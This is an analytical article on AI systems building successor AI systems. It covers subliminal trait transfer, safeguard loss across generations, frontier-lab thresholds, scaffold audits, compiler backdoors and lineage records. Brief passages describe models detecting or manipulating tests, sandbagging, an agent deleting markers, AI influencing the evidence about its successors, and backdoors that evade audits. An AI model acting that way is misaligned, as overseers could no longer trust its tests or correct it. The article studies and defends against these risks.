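The student often names the teacher's favorite. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. A student could therefore pick up an unsafe trait even if developers remove openly unsafe examples from its training data, although most of these experiments concern harmless preferences.

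Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for some animals in the Qwen model. Nief and colleagues found it for more animals in Qwen and also in Google's Gemma 3, but not in Meta's Llama 3.1. In their tests, the effect depended on the size of the LoRA add-on they trained, peaking at different sizes for different animals, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also weakened or vanished when the student's instructions changed between training and testing. They conclude that the effect is a fragile artifact of LoRA.

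Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got it without LoRA, by training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. They also found it between different models, where Cloud and colleagues' number experiments had mostly failed. They counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student, and measured how large the increase was in those runs:

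| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

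A shared origin is not strictly necessary, but it makes a very large difference. A proof by Cloud and colleagues helps explain why. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step toward the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's training objective, whatever the data are about. A builder that trains a copy of its own model meets this condition. Even a quite crude signal can pass on a preference. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often each number occurred, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%.

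Filtering the text protects even less when the teacher grades the student's writing instead of writing for it. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next word. Tang and colleagues found that preferences pass to the student this way too, usually with less training. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits have also passed between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of topics.

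A student model may not acquire exactly the trait its teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes acquire a similar trait instead. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers in studies of preferences always liked the animal in question, so a student that mentions owls may have acquired either a liking for them or just the concept of an owl. The distinction matters for a successor's goals because an agent could often think about deleting files without wanting to delete them.

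### Ten generations of owls

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, repeated the process for ten generations. They trained a copy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to name the owl when asked to choose an animal. That copy then produced number sequences, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the sequences that passed a filter. Each new copy produced the numbers for the next one. Only the first model in each lineage was trained on text about owls.

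Across three lineages, the first models mentioned owls in every answer, the next generation in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. The untrained model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The largest drop came at the first step, when the training data changed from text to numbers. After that, each generation kept on average about 86% of the previous generation's rate at first, and about 93% later. If each generation had kept only 86% through all nine of these steps, the tenth would have mentioned owls in about 14% of answers.

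The trait could also be present without showing in a model's answers. When Vo and colleagues removed the standing instructions used during training, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the direction associated with the owl training. Adding a tenth-generation model's difference to the original's activity made the original mention owls in 18.9% of answers, still without the instructions.

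Vo and colleagues selected these three lineages, two of them because an unusually large share of the first model's output passed the filter. In another lineage almost none did, and the trait died out at the first step. The researchers also restarted every generation from the same original weights. A lineage that kept training the previous generation's weights might strengthen a trait instead of gradually losing it, but nobody has tested this with their setup. An owl preference is also much simpler than a safeguard.

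A few 2026 studies track safety over several generations, but none covers close to a hundred generations. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports evidence that outcomes related to alignment can shift over a limited sequence of updates, and lists the effects of longer sequences as an open question.

### How small losses add up

Without long experiments, one can at least do the arithmetic. If a safeguard survives each generation with probability 0.99, and the generations are independent, it survives 100 of them with probability

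0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If each builder has a 99% chance of passing a safeguard on, and failures are independent, the safeguard is more likely than not to be lost after 69 generations and has a 37% chance of surviving 100. For it to have a 95% chance of surviving 100 generations, each builder would have to pass it on about 99.95% of the time, failing roughly once in 2,000. Having more safeguards doesn't help if all of them are necessary. Ten safeguards over ten generations also have a hundred chances to fail, so the probability that all ten survive is again 37%.

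The assumption of independence may be too pessimistic. Suppose half of all lineages keep the safeguard in a file that no agent can edit, so they never lose it, and the other half lose it with probability 0.02 per generation. The average probability of loss in the first generation is still 0.01, but after 100 generations the safeguard survives in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 57%, of lineages. As vulnerable lineages lose the safeguard, those that still have it are increasingly the ones that were never at risk. The owl preference also faded more slowly in later generations, though the reasons may be quite different.

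It may also be too optimistic, because one loss can make the next more likely. An agent that has stopped running safety tests won't notice when it drops something else. If the probability of loss starts at 0.01 and rises by 0.001 in each generation, the chance of surviving 100 generations is about 0.2%. Many lineages may also lose the safeguard together. If 100 lineages each independently have a 37% chance of keeping it, about 37 will probably do so. If they all depend on the same model and one flaw in that model decides the outcome, either all of them keep the safeguard or none do. The average is the same, but the second case is much more dangerous for anyone who relies on some lineages to watch the others.

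A check that puts missing safeguards back changes the result far more than a slightly more reliable builder does. Suppose that before each new agent starts work, a check looks for the safeguard and, if it is missing, finds and fixes the problem with probability d. With a loss of 0.01 per generation, the probability that the safeguard is present settles at

d / (1 − 0.99 × (1 − d))

| Missing safeguards that the check restores in each generation | Safeguard present at generation 100 | No agent in 100 generations ran without it |
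|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% |
| 10% | 92% | 40% |
| 50% | 99% | 61% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 90% |

Even a poor check keeps the safeguard in place most of the time, because a loss is no longer permanent. But it does much less to prevent an occasional unsafe generation, and a single one may do serious damage. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that in real systems, too, a correct final program doesn't show that the agents before it ran safely.

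For these numbers to hold, the check has to stay outside the lineage. If each builder passes it on, a careless builder can lose both the check and what it checks, and the original calculation applies again. The check also needs a fixed standard. Suppose an agent refuses 99% of harmful requests, the rate falls by one percentage point per generation, and the check allows a difference of two points. Every agent would pass a comparison with its parent, even though after 50 generations the agent would refuse only 49%. Comparing each agent with the first would reveal the problem in the third generation.

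The initial program is also useful for repairs. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* reports that agents recovered better from shared failures when they edited the initial program instead of the one that had failed, although the advantage depended on which model did the editing. Even after new tests had exposed a failure, old scores could still favor the faulty program over a correct repair in the archive.

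A check can't restore a goal or safeguard that it can't detect. For example, someone who tested Vo and colleagues' tenth generation only without its standing instructions would have recorded no interest in owls in three lineages.

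## What people can check when AI systems build AI systems

Whether people notice a lost safeguard depends on how well they can inspect what AI builders produce. AI builders already write a lot of code. According to a company report that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite, by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebase, up from a few percent before the company previewed Claude Code in February 2025. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February.

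Anthropic reported both figures about itself. The 80% figure measures code regardless of who decided what it should do, and engineers increasingly give Claude a goal and let it choose the method. The 26% figure comes closer to measuring who makes the decisions, but people still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and people may be hard to please about questions they have already answered. Still, an inspector who checked only that the engineering was finished would have accepted work that those researchers rejected.

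Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) judge that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is not yet self-sustaining. AI systems can do a large share of the work without reaching that point. If each gain leads only to a much smaller one, progress fades unless people keep adding to it. OpenAI took a similar view the same month, writing that "Fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today" in a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

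### What an inspector can read at each layer

People are therefore still in a position to check things. How much they learn depends on which part of an agent they look at.

| Layer | What a person can read | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | All of it, in minutes if it is short | Whatever the specification leaves open |
| Code | Every line, given enough hours | How the model will respond to the prompts in the code |
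| Memory | Every entry | How strongly an entry will influence later decisions |
| Weights | Billions of numbers with no readable meaning | Nearly everything except what tests of behavior reveal |

People can in principle read all the code that AI systems write, but a small team can quickly run out of time. Monperrus describes a team of three to seven engineers who used Codex to build a codebase of a million lines in five months without writing any of it by hand. If a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, reading the codebase once takes about 3,300 hours. Three engineers working full time for five months have about 2,600 hours. Seven engineers could finish, but they would spend more than half of their working time reading, even if no line changed after they had read it.

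Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tries to express how hard each layer is to supervise in a formula:

g = μc(1 − r)/(o + 0.05)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects the rest of the agent, r is how easily people can undo a change, and o is how well they can observe it, all on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent's written description of itself scores only 0.02 because, although it may change constantly, anyone can read it and change it back. Memory scores 0.61 and self-modified weights score 0.90. Tallam chose the inputs by judgment, so the scores illustrate the argument and aren't measurements. In the formula, memory's score would fall from 0.61 to 0.35 if people could observe it perfectly. The rest would remain because changes to memory are hard to undo.

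A small experiment shows why reading the most legible layer can mislead. Tallam gave an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini a self-description that called for careful reasoning, then replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers. The agent built up a memory from conversations with users who preferred speed and confidence. Finally, Tallam restored the original description and kept the memory. A judge model scored how decisive the agent's answers were on five tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 under the new description and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the change remained:

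(5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

An inspector who compared the agent's description before and after would have found no difference. But the experiment did not include an agent that kept the original description throughout and talked to the same impatient users. The users' preferences alone may have filled the memory with advice to be quick. If so, the edited description had little effect, though the warning about memory would still hold.

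Weights are the hardest layer to inspect. Researchers can sometimes find a trait in a model's internal activity. Vo and colleagues found the owl preference this way, but they knew which trait to look for.

### Do audits miss rewritten scaffolds?

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that safety auditors look for changes in the wrong place. If new tools can improve an agent's performance while its weights stay frozen, an audit that tracks only the weights will miss the improvement. An auditor who checked only whether the model had changed would have treated the Darwin Gödel Machine's first and best agents as the same system.

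Companies already test their models in good scaffolds, so the argument is about when they test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires testing with the best scaffolds available at the time, and OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what a model can do. According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, Google DeepMind also adds scaffolding and extra computation when it tests.

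Evaluators can partly allow for an agent's later changes to its scaffold by testing the model in a strong scaffold of their own. Suppose the model passes 60% of a set of dangerous tasks in their scaffold, while an agent running on the same model starts at 30%. If the agent rewrites its scaffold and reaches 50%, it is still below the level the evaluators measured. But if it builds a better scaffold than theirs and nobody tests it again, it could exceed that level undetected.

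The published rules differ in what prompts a new assessment:

| Framework | Triggers tied to training or a new model | Triggers that could cover a rewritten scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements (as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe it) | Off-cycle updates on the risks of individual models |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | A new frontier model for release, or an updated model with unexpectedly large gains | An agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, or a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model |
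| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Further post-training that materially changes a model's capabilities | Riskier uses or integrations, serious incidents, and a decision every six months on whether to update |
| Google DeepMind | The end of a post-training run (as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe it) | None that they report |

*Effective compute* combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. If both triple, effective compute rises ninefold.

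Anthropic's row needs some caution because the six-month interval dates from the October 2024 version of its policy, which the company has since rewritten around Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models. In its notes on the changes, Anthropic (2026) says that the May 2026 version refines the off-cycle updates, but not whether a new scaffold would prompt one. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version of Google DeepMind's framework in September 2025, and the company updated it in April 2026.

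The claim is too strong for OpenAI, whose frameworks have several triggers that don't require any training. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that the *Preparedness Framework* covers significant agents that the company only uses internally, but they don't discuss its coverage of "significant new features" and other deployment changes that make an earlier report inapplicable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, adds riskier integrations as a reason to update reports on models that fall under the EU's AI Act.

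However, all of them depend on someone at OpenAI noticing a change and judging it significant. An agent may improve through a hundred small edits, none of which looks like a significant new feature. The six-monthly decision helps only when change is slow. The Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 new agents in about two weeks, and at that pace a system would make about 1,000 in six months. OpenAI may also skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

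Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues are right that none of the rules they cite automatically requires retesting when a scaffold is rewritten. Whether this omission is dangerous depends on how far scaffolds can extend a frozen model's abilities. They have proposed an experiment to measure this, but nobody has run it. They also expect their own criterion to produce false alarms, because a scaffold can keep growing while the gains from it shrink.

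### When AI-driven research becomes a reason for alarm

The same frameworks define a point at which AI has taken over so much AI research that stronger protection is needed. Each framework has one condition about AI replacing researchers and another about speed. The Google DeepMind row in the table gives the levels as of 2025.

| Company | AI replaces researchers | AI speeds up progress |
|---|---|---|
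| Anthropic | Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI, "Critical" level | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A new generation of models takes one-fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a roughly comparable cost | Progress runs substantially faster than historical rates |

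Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes doubled progress as two years' growth in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Making each researcher twice as productive would not necessarily double progress, because research also needs computing power and time for experiments.

OpenAI's lower "High" level requires stronger security and applies when a model helps researchers, compared with their work in 2024, as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. At the Critical level, OpenAI would halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's plan at its threshold relies on logging, alignment tests and published reports with outside review, and includes no automatic halt.

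*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on LessWrong, objects that one of OpenAI's conditions can be met late, because progress must first run at five times its old speed for several months. If "several" means six, the company would by then have made as much progress as it used to make in two and a half years. The post also criticizes OpenAI for certifying itself, since self-improvement was the only tracked category in its GPT-5.5 report with no outside evaluators. The objection about delay is weaker against the other condition, a superhuman research agent, because OpenAI could in principle detect such an agent before progress speeds up.

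Alternatively, the post proposes that an independent body halt development when a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two months. This threshold is easier to define, but the body would need a collection of two-month tasks with reliable scoring, which would be expensive to make.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold the company then used for AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective assessments than it would like. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI is rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, so its definitions may change soon.

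Speed is also an indirect measure of what people can check, because a lineage that improves at an ordinary pace may still produce agents that nobody understands, and a fast one may leave excellent records. OpenAI later proposed industry-wide limits and suggested that the first capability threshold should prioritize how well people can monitor a model, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. That is a more direct measure, but someone still has to turn it into a test.

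### A compromise that the source code doesn't show

A review of source code can fail even if the reviewer understands every line. In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler with two alterations hidden in its machine code. The first adds a backdoor when the compiler compiles a certain program, such as the one that checks passwords. The second adds both alterations when it compiles a new version of the compiler.

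The attacker can then delete the alterations from the source. Anyone who reads the compiler's source will find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the existing compiler produces another compromised one. The usual bootstrap check doesn't detect the alterations, because a compiler that reproduces itself exactly also reproduces them. Thompson concluded that you can't fully trust code that you did not create yourself.

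Monperrus warns that a compromise in a model's weights could affect every program the model writes. The warning rests on a parallel with compilers. The weights resemble a compiler's machine code because people can't read them and another company may update them.

The parallel is useful but incomplete, because Thompson's compiler writes its alterations into each new compiler, whereas in the coding-agent bootstrap both generated programs could call the same model. If that model were compromised, it could behave badly whenever either program called it, without having put anything in their code for a reviewer to find. An agent that trains its successor's weights is closer to Thompson's case, and subliminal learning suggests that a trait could pass through training data that look harmless.

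### Compiling twice with a different compiler

Software engineers do have a defense against Thompson's attack. David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, published it in 2005 as *diverse double-compiling*. Suppose someone distrusts a compiler X that is supposed to come from the source text S, and that produces an exact copy of itself when it compiles S. The test needs another compiler, T, from an independent origin:

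1. Run T on S. The output, C₁, is a working compiler.
2. Run C₁ on S. The output is C₂.
3. Compare C₂ with X, bit by bit.

As in an ordinary bootstrap, C₁ follows the translation rules in S whichever compiler produced it, so C₂ contains exactly the instructions those rules prescribe for S. An unaltered X contains the same instructions. If X contains a hidden alteration that isn't in S, C₂ won't contain it, and the two won't match.

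T can be slow or even have a backdoor, as long as it compiles S correctly. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to compromise T so that it produces the same hidden alteration in C₂, which is unlikely because T has an independent origin.

A match shows that the machine code X corresponds to the source S. Somebody still has to read S to check that it is harmless, but the match makes reading it worthwhile because X contains nothing that isn't in S. Wheeler later applied the method to GCC, a widely used compiler.

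A related defense is to start with a compiler small enough for a person to audit. Monperrus cites Camlboot, a project that rebuilt the compiler for the OCaml language this way. An agent's scaffold can be just as small, but the agent still depends on a model whose weights nobody can audit.

### Why the comparison fails for language models

Wheeler's test requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same source. A language model normally chooses each word or part of a word, called a *token*, at random from the options it considers likely. Two runs of the same model on the same prompt will therefore differ. Suppose that at each step the second run makes the same choice as the first with probability 0.99. For a program of 2,000 tokens, the chance of an exact match is

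0.99²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000000002

or about two in a billion. A mismatch is therefore no evidence of tampering.

Engineers can reduce this variation between runs by always selecting the model's most likely next token. Small differences may remain, because the order in which hardware adds numbers can affect rounding and occasionally change which token ranks first. With enough control over the hardware and software, engineers could probably make the runs identical. But this would only show that the model's output is repeatable, which would also be true of a compromised model.

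The test needs a different builder, and the main obstacle is the incomplete specification, not randomness. Two honest compilers that follow S must translate it in the same way, but two honest models that follow a 926-word specification may still write different programs, because it leaves thousands of choices open. A specification could only settle all of those choices by being so detailed that it was itself a program.

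Matching scaffolds also wouldn't show that the weights are harmless, because neither program contains them. To apply Wheeler's idea to weights, someone would have to retrain them on the same data with independent software and get exactly the same numbers. For a large model, this would cost as much as the original training, and small numerical differences would grow as training went on. A match would show that the weights came from the data, but not that the data were harmless, and no one can read all the data to check.

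Inspectors can compare behavior instead. They have two models from different companies each build an agent from the specification, run both agents on the same tests, and examine every disagreement. The tests will probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. If it responds to one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have only a 1% chance of hitting it. Agents without backdoors also disagree often. If they differ on 5% of the tests, a reviewer has 500 disagreements to examine, which takes about 42 hours at five minutes each, and a tired reviewer may well dismiss the one caused by a backdoor.

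### Reviewing the specification and pinning the model

Monperrus recommends that people review the specification, since an error there affects every program generated from it. This check takes the least effort. He suggests limiting the specification to 1,500 words, or about 15 minutes of reading. At that pace, the specification for Attractor, a larger project, would take nearly six hours because it has about 34,900 words. Reviewers can notice a missing rule, such as one that requires permission before deleting files, while it is still easy to add. Review does not reveal where a program departs from the specification, how it behaves in cases the specification leaves open, or flaws in the model's weights.

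Monperrus goes further and proposes that teams treat generated code as disposable, because a model can regenerate it at any time. This is bad for safety because outputs vary, so regenerating an agent after an accident would produce a different program from the one that caused it. The original code is evidence, as are the logs of how the builder wrote it, which he does advise keeping.

He also advises *pinning* the model, or fixing the exact version that every build uses. This prevents a provider's update from silently changing the whole lineage, and it makes test results easier to interpret because a change in behavior can't come from new weights. Anyone who holds the weights can verify the version with a *hash*, a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if any bit of the file does. A customer who reaches the model over the internet has to trust the provider about which version is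 running.

Pinning a model version can't detect a flaw in that version and may keep the flawed version in use for longer. It also doesn't control an agent's memory, which can change the agent's behavior every day. Pinning takes almost no human time until somebody changes the version, which puts every earlier test result in question. If agents train new weights in each generation, the version changes every generation.

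### Keeping a record of the lineage

A lineage record lets people trace an agent's origins in the way that a manufacturer traces a faulty part. For every agent, it should contain at least:

- the agent's parent and the builder that made it
- hashes of its weights and scaffold, and a copy of the scaffold
- the builder's instructions and the full log of the build
- the memory and permissions that the agent inherited
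- its test results, and the name of the person who approved it

If someone finds a flaw in one agent, the record shows where the flaw came from and which descendants may share it, so people can shut those down without stopping every agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine project kept every version of its agents' code, which is how researchers caught the agent that had deleted the markers. Anthropic's policy calls for much broader records, with central logs of all critical AI development and AI systems that search them for security threats, suspicious behavior by people or AI, and training that departs from the company's published principles.

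A record may be incomplete or inaccurate, because an agent may start another agent on a machine that keeps no logs, or alter the logs if it has permission to write to them. The record also shows that an agent's weights changed, but not what the change did.

People have time to read only part of the record. One person can review 80 edits in two weeks, at 20 minutes each, or about 27 hours in total. Reviewing a hundred such lineages in the same two weeks would take about 2,700 hours. If reviewers read a random 5% of the edits, they have a 5% chance of seeing any particular harmful one, but a 64% chance of seeing at least one example of a harmful change that appears in 20 edits. They can improve their odds by starting with edits to permissions, tests and logs, and with agents that have many descendants.

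### Testing again after a scaffold change

Re-testing is the most direct response to the audit claim. Whenever the scaffold changes, the developers repeat the safety tests and compare the results with those of the first agent. This would catch a new tool that makes dangerous tasks easier, or a new prompt that weakens refusals. It would miss anything the tests don't cover, and it may miss an agent that behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. OpenAI lists *sandbagging*, a tendency to underperform in evaluations, among the capabilities it studies.

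Someone also has to decide what counts as a change. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models. Inspect records the tools and environment that an agent starts with, so people can make comparisons later. But an agent may write a new tool halfway through a run, and the standard description of a test doesn't record whether that gave it new abilities. Under a rule that only compares scaffolds between runs, people would miss such a tool unless the agent kept it.

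Testing after every edit is safest, and computers can do most of the testing. People still have to examine failures and write new tests, because a lineage of agents may adapt to tests that are reused. Testing only after important edits saves time but requires a person or program to recognize which edits are important.

Developers increasingly want AI systems to do this reading and sorting. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work to strengthen monitoring at every stage of training. An AI monitor can read far more than a person, but if it runs on the same weights as the builder, it may miss the same problems. According to Anthropic's policy, AI systems inside a company might also influence both how their successors are trained and the evidence people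 use to judge whether those successors are safe. The policy recommends treating key evidence as possibly manipulated once AI does much of that analysis.

People can check the monitor without reading everything it reads by planting edits with known faults in the record and counting how many it reports. Anthropic plans similar adversarial tests of its auditing methods. If a monitor finds all 20 planted faults, people can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 14% of faults like those. The result doesn't extend to kinds of fault that nobody planted.
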